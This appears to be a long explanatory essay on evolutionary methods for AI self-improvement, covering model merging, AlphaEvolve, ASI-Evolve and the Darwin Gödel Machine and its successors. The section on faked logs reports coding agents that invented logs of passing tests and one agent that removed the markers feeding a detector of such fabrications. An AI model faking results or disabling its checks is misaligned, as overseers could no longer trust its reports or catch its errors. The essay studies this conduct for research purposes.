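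They used a problem called the Royal Road, which should have been ideal for crossover. Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones earns 8 points, and any other block earns nothing.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared a genetic algorithm with a hill-climber that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the string of all ones, while the hill-climber needed 6,179.

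The genetic algorithm was slow because of what the researchers call hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its descendants soon fill the population and carry along the zeros in its other blocks, replacing ones that other strings had collected in those positions. The hill-climber avoids this because it has no population. It also accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it can keep changing bits until a block happens to fill with ones. Two other hill-climbers that moved only when the score rose never finished within 256,000 evaluations.

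Recombination could have done much better in principle. Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised algorithm that tries a fresh random string each time and splices any newly found block into a saved string. A random string contains a given block with probability 1/256, so finding all eight takes about

256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 700 evaluations

The hill-climber takes roughly eight times as long or more, because each flip tests only one block and many flips are wasted on finished blocks. With N blocks, the ideal algorithm is about N times faster, but it can't be used in practice because it has to know the blocks in advance.

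The team then designed a version with 16 blocks and smaller rewards, so that an early winner would spread more slowly. The genetic algorithm reached the higher levels of this version faster than the hill-climber, and it reached the third of four levels about twice as often, though neither reached the top within a million evaluations. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) later presented another toy problem, on which crossover clearly beat hill-climbing. So crossover can help when a problem is made of separable parts, but the population also has to preserve different partial solutions long enough for crossover to combine them.

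### Keeping the parents different

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, Sakana AI's second method and an attempt to do this with whole networks. M2N2 keeps an archive of models, merges two at a time, and adds the child to the archive if it outperforms the worst model there. Each merge picks a random point in the list of weights. The child's weights are closer to one parent's before that point and closer to the other's after it, so the boundaries between inherited parts can also evolve over many merges.

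Competition for credit preserves variety among the models. Each test question carries a fixed amount of credit, split among the models that solve it. If ten models solve a question worth one point, each gets a tenth of a point, while a model that alone solves another question gets the full point. A mediocre model with a rare skill can therefore survive. The method pairs models for merging by attraction, which favours a second parent that does well on the questions the first one fails.

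On small networks that classify handwritten digits, an ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster with crossover than without it, but ended with a worse result because its members had become alike. M2N2 kept improving for longer. The team then merged two language models with 7 billion weights each.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (an earlier version) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
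| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged with an ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Merged with M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The merged model has the best average, but it is worse than each parent at that parent's speciality, and it lost nearly half of WizardMath's mathematical ability. Keeping both parents and sending each question to the right one would give an average of 81.6. Most of the improvement over the parents came from merging itself, since the ordinary algorithm already reached 60.1. Abrantes and colleagues say attraction played a crucial role, but removing it lowered the average by only 0.45 points, which is within the variation between runs.

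This experiment didn't use mutation because random changes work badly on large models. The archive could therefore contain only mixtures of the two starting models, so this approach is unlikely to produce skills that neither model had.

### Merging over six generations

Gilestro tested merging over several generations while the models kept learning. This is the most informative test of repeated merging so far, although it is a single-author preprint that used small models and only three training runs per rule. Three lineages started from the same model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill out of six, such as answering science questions, and practised some of its old ones. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so at first each had skills that the others lacked.

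| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 27% |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 79% |
| Merge for the first generations, then stop | 79% |

Lineages that could merge led early, 68% to 60%, but those that never merged caught up. A single model that learned all six skills also reached 80%. When Gilestro added selection, by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation, the final levels hardly changed. Recombination made learning faster but did not raise the final level, partly because the design had every lineage learn every skill anyway.

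Lineages collapsed when merging was compulsory. The cause seems to be something that builds up over the generations, perhaps the amount of training or the number of skills packed into one set of weights, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. Two of the tasks also had conflicting answer formats. Both asked for a choice between two options, but one required "yes/no" and the other "1/2". This conflict doesn't seem to have started the collapse, because lineages that were given the two tasks only in the last two generations began to collapse before then.

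A separate experiment merged three specialists once, without further training. On easy tasks, the merged model with 7 billion weights scored 87% overall, while the best specialist scored 81%. On hard tasks, the model made by averaging the three only matched the best specialist, at 41%, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 50%.

Gilestro compares this with an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. If children were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage, and it would soon vanish. Genes aren't diluted this way because a child inherits each one whole or not at all, as MacKay assumed when he calculated how much recombination speeds up evolution. When weights are averaged, however, a change found in only one of three parents enters the average at a third of its strength. That may be why the search by Akiba and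 colleagues settled on recipes whose strengths added up to nearly 2 instead of 1.

These experiments suggest that merging can combine existing skills in one model using little compute, and that the merged model can solve problems that need two of those skills at once. They give little support to premise 1, because none produced a general ability beyond what the parents already had between them. They give even less support to premise 4, because later generations gained little or got worse.

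### Two million models on Hugging Face

A large population of models already exists outside the laboratory on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, alter and publish again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models came from which among 1.86 million on the site, which has since passed three million. People choose which models to copy, and researchers dispute whether their many separate choices amount to an ecosystem or only to selective breeding by many people.

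Most lines of descent are short. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. The ten largest families grew quickly and then levelled off.

The study treats the labels and descriptions that developers attach to their models as the models' DNA. By this measure, related models resemble each other, but siblings are more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because each sibling would drift from the parent in its own direction. Here, siblings tend to change in the same direction. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and two developers each fine-tune it for English, the children match each other better than either matches the parent.

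The drift has a consistent direction in several traits:

- About 15% of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent. The changes mostly run from restrictive company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.
- Descendants list fewer languages, and increasingly only English.
- Descriptions shrink to about half the parent's length, and more of them come from templates.

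Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits create these pressures. Some of the resemblance between siblings could come from software that fills in the same labels for everyone. The records don't include weights or test scores, so they can't show whether later generations are more capable. A model may still handle a language that its page no longer lists.

The study leaves merged models out of its comparison of related models, partly because they are much rarer than fine-tuned ones. But in 2024, Akiba and colleagues described a leading public ranking of open models as dominated by merges. One experiment, Automerger, had begun automatically merging pairs of models picked at random from the ranking's top 20. Akiba and colleagues expected the resulting models to become good at the ranking's tests and not much else.

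Merging also needs access to the models' weights, which the companies with the strongest models mostly keep private. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, rates merging as highly relevant to open and specialised models but less relevant to the large single models at the frontier.

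## AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes the mutations

A language model can also contribute to evolution without any change to its weights, by writing the mutations for other programs. Its knowledge of human code lets it find useful edits in far fewer tries than random mutation would.

AutoML-Zero, which a Google team published in 2020, shows how far evolution can get without that knowledge. It assembled machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations, changed them at random and kept the ones that learned best. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, neither of which had been built into it. But people had known of both for decades, and the search tested enormous numbers of programs to find them.

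In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced the random changes with changes proposed by a language model trained on code. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve also benefits from a larger language model, whereas FunSearch did not.

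### One round, step by step

A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent from a database of past programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and outputs, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
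3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. It stores promising new programs in the database with their scores.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent network has three blocks of layers. The model doubles the number of blocks so that the network can learn more complex features, and switches to a training method that keeps the weights small to reduce the risk that the larger network fits its training examples too closely. A blind mutation would almost never combine two such complementary changes.

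The inspirations also allow a kind of recombination. A language model can take an idea from one program and rewrite it to fit another, instead of splicing the two blindly.

The database combines islands with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which groups candidates by traits and keeps the best of each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits. A long program can therefore survive even if a shorter one scores better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of two models, writes most of the edits, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds a better one.

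### The results and what they improved on

The best-known result concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. The saving is only 2%, but it applies again each time a larger matrix is broken down into 4×4 blocks. (Mathematicians already knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those don't extend to larger matrices in this way. An earlier DeepMind system had also got down to 47, but only for arithmetic with the two values 0 and 1.)

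AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 mutations, the language model made many changes to the program, including adding random noise to help it explore and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the numbers so that only exact methods would count, and recorded the fewest multiplications the program had reached.

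Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were slight. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how to set them up.

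The engineering results had practical baselines. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor time to spare, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for deciding which machine should get a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would take half of each, the machine scores −3. If it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the machine scores about −10.1, so the formula avoids lopsided placements. Google tested the formula in a simulator, then used it across all its data centres. Compared with the rule it replaced, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

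AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for cutting them into pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days of automated experiments. The same work would have taken engineers months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

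### How much of this is evolution?

Novikov and colleagues tested the system on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem with one part removed at a time. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time and none of its own earlier attempts. This version did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks, as did a version whose prompts lacked background on the problem. Using only a small language model also worsened the results on matrix multiplication. These comparisons rest on three runs per version.

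Independent researchers could not check them by rerunning AlphaEvolve on equal terms, because no public implementation allowed it (*TurboEvolve*, 2026). *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) therefore compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model some of its earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without crashing. Each method could spend $20 on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, four of which are shown here.

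| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Shown earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| A bound in Fourier analysis (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

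Independently generated programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that showed the model its earlier programs did so on six. With that second method, new programs can inherit from earlier ones, but high scorers aren't favoured as parents. Selecting good parents, the central idea of evolutionary search, seems to have added little at this budget.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. AlphaEvolve did far better on the touching-spheres problem, one of the two tasks where Novikov's team found that evolution helped. Gideoni and colleagues point out that it probably also had more money and more expert advice, so the whole gap can't be attributed to evolution. Results for other open systems are mixed too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its island-based system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

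Human knowledge made a larger difference than the choice of search method in some of Gideoni's tests. With a prompt full of expert hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs. Without the hints, it did so in one of three. On the Fourier bound, AlphaEvolve and every other method improved the previous record of 0.3523 by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues then widened the class of functions being searched by restating the problem, which none of these systems does itself. With the restated problem, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large.

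For premise 1, this means the language model and the people who set up the problems deserve much of the credit for AlphaEvolve's results. It is hard to say how much selection contributed.

### The loop back into Gemini

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has made Gemini cheaper to train, so this is a real case of an AI system improving the process that produces it. The size of the effect is easy to work out. A 1% cut multiplies training time by 0.99, and

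0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

Halving the training time would therefore take 69 equal rounds. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months. At three months per round, 69 rounds would take about 17 years. For comparison, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as in the earlier estimates, companies add 1% to their computing power about every two days.

Later rounds might also save less than the first. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, and if that saves 1% of training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it. Cutting the kernel's remaining time to zero would save roughly another 4%. Gains beyond that have to come from other parts of the process, and engineers usually start with the parts that offer the most. If each round saved half as much as the one before, the total saving would never reach 2%.

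Premise 4 also requires AlphaEvolve's discoveries to make Gemini better at proposing edits, not just cheaper to train. Better models do improve AlphaEvolve, but 1% more training adds very little skill. Novikov and colleagues suggested a more direct route, training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results so that it can produce similar ones unaided. They expected this to improve the next AlphaEvolve as well, but in 2025 it was still a proposal.

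A year later, AlphaEvolve had spread to many more problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists these results among others:

- A 30% reduction in one type of error in reading DNA.
- A rise from 14% to over 88% in how often a neural network finds a workable solution to a power-grid problem.
- A 20% cut in the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.
- A doubling of the speed at which the payments company Klarna trains one of its largest models.

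The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. All of these are the company's own claims, and most include little detail about the baseline. If the Klarna claim is right, AlphaEvolve's gain there equals 69 rounds of improvement at Gemini's rate. Presumably Klarna's code had more room for improvement than a kernel that Google's specialists had already tuned, which fits the expectation that gains shrink as a system gets better.

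Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, and all Google Cloud customers have had access to it since July 2026, according to a later update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Pushmeet Kohli, one of its developers, speaks of "self-improving algorithms". The phrase is misleading for most of these applications, because the algorithms that Gemini improves do not improve Gemini in turn.

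### ASI-Evolve: evolving the parts of a language model

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training more efficient without changing what Gemini learns. *ASI-Evolve*, by Xu, Mi and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026), used a similar loop to evolve the design of language models, their training data and their training algorithms. Before each proposal, the system also consults a store of knowledge from human research. After each experiment, the language model that makes the proposals reads the full record and writes down the lessons.

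For model design, the team targeted attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers have designed versions in which it grows only in proportion to the length, and the team started from one called DeltaNet. Over 1,773 rounds, the system tested its proposals in models with about 20 million weights, then retested the promising ones in models with 340 million, where 105 of them beat DeltaNet.

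The team then trained five of the 105 at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01 across 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a leading human design. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by just 0.07 points and scored below Mamba2, so success in a small model didn't reliably predict success in a larger one. The designs may also run slower than human ones, because the system didn't write the specialised chip code that makes such models fast.

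The other two experiments gave larger gains, though they depend on the baseline:

- Models with 3 billion weights averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks after training on text that the system had cleaned, against 40.17 with the original text. The best collection prepared by people gave 42.42, which reduces the lead to 1.7 points.
- An evolved training algorithm scored 31.67% on a 2024 mathematics competition, where GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that evolution strategies competed with earlier, scored 20%. The competition has 30 questions, so this is a difference of three or four.

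Most of the ideas came from people. Before the search for attention designs began, the team loaded the store with about 150 entries from 100 research papers. By the team's own analysis, 51.7% of all proposals drew on that store, 38.2% drew on the system's earlier experiments, and 10.1% were new. Ideas drawn from earlier experiments made up a larger share of the 105 successful designs, 44.8%, so the system was learning from its own results. The new ideas failed more often than the rest and made up only 6.6% of the successful designs, or about seven.

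Weixian Xu, the lead author, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people always propose "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas", according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. The result compares benchmark gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points and doesn't measure speed, so the article is wrong to describe the system as nearly three times faster at improving itself than people are. Xu and colleagues also don't report that any of the models they trained proposed the next designs, so the experiment doesn't test whether gains compound.

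### The need for an evaluator

Every system in this section depends on a program that can score candidates without human help. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement AlphaEvolve's main limitation. The program has to be fast, because a search needs hundreds or thousands of scores. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate if many machines share the work. Each of ASI-Evolve's attention designs took hours to train. Even at one hour each, 1,773 rounds run one after another would take 74 days.

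It also has to be hard to exploit, or the search will favor programs that score well without solving the problem. Google's engineers dealt with this largely by ensuring that a bad candidate could be slow but not wrong. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that another program has already found able to run the job, and the kernel rule changes how the matrices are divided but not the answer. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code that was easier to break, making another kernel 32% faster, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

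Even an unbiased evaluator can mislead a search if its scores are noisy. Suppose that a search produces 50 agent scaffolds, all of which would answer 30% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on 100 questions. By luck alone, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best will typically score about 40%, so the search will report a ten-point gain that doesn't exist. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when several methods designed scaffolds for competition mathematics. The winning scaffolds dropped by more than 10 points on new questions, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Some of the drop may have come from harder questions, since this simple method also lost about 5 points. Retesting the most promising candidates helped, but it takes more computing.

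A generation may take minutes, as premise 3 supposes, but writing a good evaluator takes people a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Much of general intelligence has no such evaluator. No program can quickly and reliably score whether a research question is worth asking, whether a theory explains the evidence or merely fits it, whether a company's ten-year plan is sound, or whether someone has understood what another person needs. Some of these judgements can only be checked years later, and for others, people disagree about what would count as a right answer. The ability to cope with a truly new situation is even harder to test, because whoever writes the test has to think of the situation first.

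A language model can act as the judge instead, and ASI-Evolve used one to rate how innovative its designs were. But the search will then find whatever the model rates highly, whether or not it is good. AlphaEvolve also accepts such ratings, though its developers had not tuned it for them.

The best reply is that nobody needs to score general intelligence directly. Language models have become more capable across many fields as they got better at predicting text, and prediction error is easy to measure. If evolution keeps finding designs that predict better with the same amount of computation, broader abilities might follow without being tested separately. This is probably the strongest case for premise 1 in its present form. It depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to very large ones, where each test is a full training run. In ASI-Evolve's results, the gains had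 already become uneven at 1.3 billion weights.

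## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve improve other programs, but the code that runs the search stays mostly as people wrote it. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite that code too. While it works on problems, one part of it searches for a mathematical proof that a change to its own code would raise its expected utility, which is how well it can be expected to do at the goal its makers gave it. When it finds a proof, it makes the change. It can rewrite the proof searcher in the same way.

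If its assumptions are true, a Gödel machine never changes itself for the worse, because it must first prove that each change helps. Such proofs are hard to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on the underlying model's training, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Since nobody can prove whether such a change will help, their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), lets a coding agent edit its own code, tests the result, and keeps it if it works. The DGM came from Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no self-rewriting system of this kind was feasible before powerful language-model agents arrived.

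### One round of self-modification

The DGM starts with a single, simple agent. Its scaffold is a set of Python files with two tools, one that runs commands and one that views, creates or overwrites whole files. The language model underneath is frozen, meaning that its weights never change, so only the scaffold evolves. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
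3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. In an archive of three agents, the formula might work out like this:

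| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The formula favors B, which is a little weaker than A but has no children yet, and it never rules out C.

Premise 4 applies at the third step. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also produce better child agents. The rest of the process doesn't evolve. People wrote o1's instructions, the selection formula and the tests, so the DGM is closer to selective breeding than to an ecosystem.

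### Two weeks and $22,000

The team tested its agents on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix problems that users reported in real Python projects, and Polyglot has 225 shorter exercises in six programming languages. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and produced one child agent in each of its 80 rounds. It took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per child, and cost about $22,000. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks and the best one solved 50%.

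On Polyglot, where the agents used o3-mini to attempt the tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best agent scored about seven points lower on the full set, so part of its gain was either luck or specific to the search exercises.

Most of the improvements were practical. One of the most productive edits let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made it try again if it had changed only the tests, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The team had deliberately kept the first agent bare, which left plenty of room for such gains. In two weeks, the DGM roughly caught up with OpenHands, an open-source agent that human engineers had already built, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench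 tasks using the same model.

On Polyglot, a better model helped more than evolution did. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the first agent scored 35.6%, more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini. The evolved scaffold added only 1.2 points to that, so most of what the search found probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench carried over much better. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, and it scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This supports premise 1 for coding.

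In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified, stopped treating it as a good measure of coding ability because an audit had found faulty tests and signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI rated it flawed that September. These faults probably distort the scores more than the rise from 20% to 50%, since both agents ran on the same model. The DGM's 200 tasks also came from only three software projects. When o1 proposed improvements, it had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, though the team found no sign of agents with memorised answers.

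### How much came from self-modification

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

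In the second version, a fixed agent edits the evolving agents that solve tasks. This version still reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points didn't require self-improvement. Extra spending may explain some of the other 11, because the full run cost more than twice as much as this version, which the team estimates cost about $10,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra cost. That is reasonable, but we don't know what the fixed editor would have achieved with another $12,000.

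There is more direct evidence that the editing itself improved. In the full DGM, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. Evolved agents produced fewer broken ones, which is a basic gain in the ability to make further improvements.

The version without an archive did very badly, but comparing the full system with it overstates the archive's value, because that version had to build on its latest agent even after a harmful edit. The version that always built on its best agent is a fairer comparison, and it scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. As in Avida, the lineage that led to the best result included weaker variants. Two of its agents scored worse than their parents.

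### Faked logs and missing markers

Some agents in the experiments claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its tests had run and passed. The log became part of the model's next input, so the agent continued as though its code had passed. The paper associates this behaviour with very long inputs.

The researchers tried to evolve a solution. Their software inserted markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding this, and a second if it also used tools in every call. The run lasted 150 rounds, with three tasks per agent.

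Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the record of tool use and tried methods such as deleting made-up results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the detector found nothing wrong, so the agent could keep inventing results.

It isn't clear that the edit was deliberate cheating. The model's comment in the code describes a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might make innocently. The edit got full marks either way, much as Ofria's test in Avida passed programs that copied themselves quickly only outside the test. Hiding the detection code from the agents made such hacking less frequent but didn't prevent it. The researchers caught the hacking by reading the archive, which records every change. That was easy for a lineage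 with two modifications and would be much harder for one with thousands.

A search can also produce misleading evaluation results without anything that looks like cheating. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a robotics study in which a system kept accepting changes that passed their tests, while the robot never succeeded at its task.

### Judging parents by their descendants

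If always choosing the best agent as the parent works worse than choosing from a wider range of agents, an agent's own score must be a poor guide to its value as a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses the scores of the agent's descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Huxley's notion of a clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The machine's developers call their measure clade-level metaproductivity.

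Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solved 40 of 120, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 78 of 120. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, solved 70 of 180 tasks, or 39%, and B's solved 102 of 180, or 57%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually picks B as the parent because B's clade did better, even though A's own score is higher.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, explain how the choice works. For each agent the system draws a random number that tends to fall near its clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary widely when a clade has had few tests and less as results come in, so a little-tested clade still gets chances. The system also decides at each step whether to test an existing agent on another task or create a new one. It creates one only if

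Nᵅ ≥ number of agents

where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, for example, 400 tests would allow new agents until there were more than 20. This stops the archive from filling up with agents that the system knows little about.

For premise 4, a clade's record is a better measure than a single score because it includes how well an agent's descendants perform. But descendants may do well because their ancestor was good at editing code, or only because they all inherited one useful tool from it, and the record doesn't distinguish the two.

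### An editable improver

The DGM's reasoning does not hold outside coding, because an agent that got better at writing poetry would not thereby get better at editing its own code. Even in coding, o1's fixed instructions limit what the agents try. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents, in a single editable program. The meta agent can read the whole archive and its test results, and it can rewrite its own procedure for making changes. The language model and the tests remain fixed, as does parent selection in the main experiments.

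In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the score on Polyglot rose from 0.084 to 0.267. On paper review, where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper, it rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Random guessing should get about half of these predictions right, so the score of zero probably means that the first agent gave its answers in a form the evaluator couldn't use. Much of the gain on paper review may have come from fixing the form of the answers rather than from better predictions.

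Hyperagents describes its gains on Polyglot as comparable to the DGM's, at about 18 points against 16.5. That is a respectable result for a system not tailored to coding, but letting the improver rewrite itself brought no clear advantage in the field where the DGM already worked.

The most interesting experiment tested whether the system had learned how to improve agents. The team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, and had them create agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. The hyperagents did this well. In the earlier runs, meta agents had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track each version's performance, which are useful for any task.

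Chen and colleagues objected that the test moved the evolved task agent along with the evolved meta agent, so the new agents might have done well only because they started from better code. A revision of *Hyperagents* dated November 2026 addresses this with a comparison in which the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This is some of the best evidence so far for premise 4, since an improver got better and its improvement worked in another field. It doesn't show that such gains continue, because some improvements, such as starting to keep notes, can only be made once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

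### Learning from the rest of the population

All the systems described so far leave most of the archive unused when they edit an agent. A typical edit starts from one of the agent's failures, even though the archive holds hundreds of attempts by its relatives. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but adds two kinds of edit. The first is based on comparing an agent's attempts at different tasks to look for a recurring weakness. The second is based on comparing attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages.

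The second is a form of recombination, like AlphaEvolve's borrowing of ideas from other programs. When one agent solves a task and the other fails, the agent that failed studies the record of the successful attempt and works out its own version of what made it succeed.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparison should help. A scaffold has many features, some faulty, and a task needs several features to work at once. Suppose one failed task needs features 1 to 5, and another needs features 4 to 8. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in feature 4 or 5, so the chance of picking the right feature to repair rises from one in five to one in two. The new edits also did better in the team's simulations, but the team set the size of this advantage by hand, so the simulations show what would follow from better diagnosis, not whether agents achieve it.

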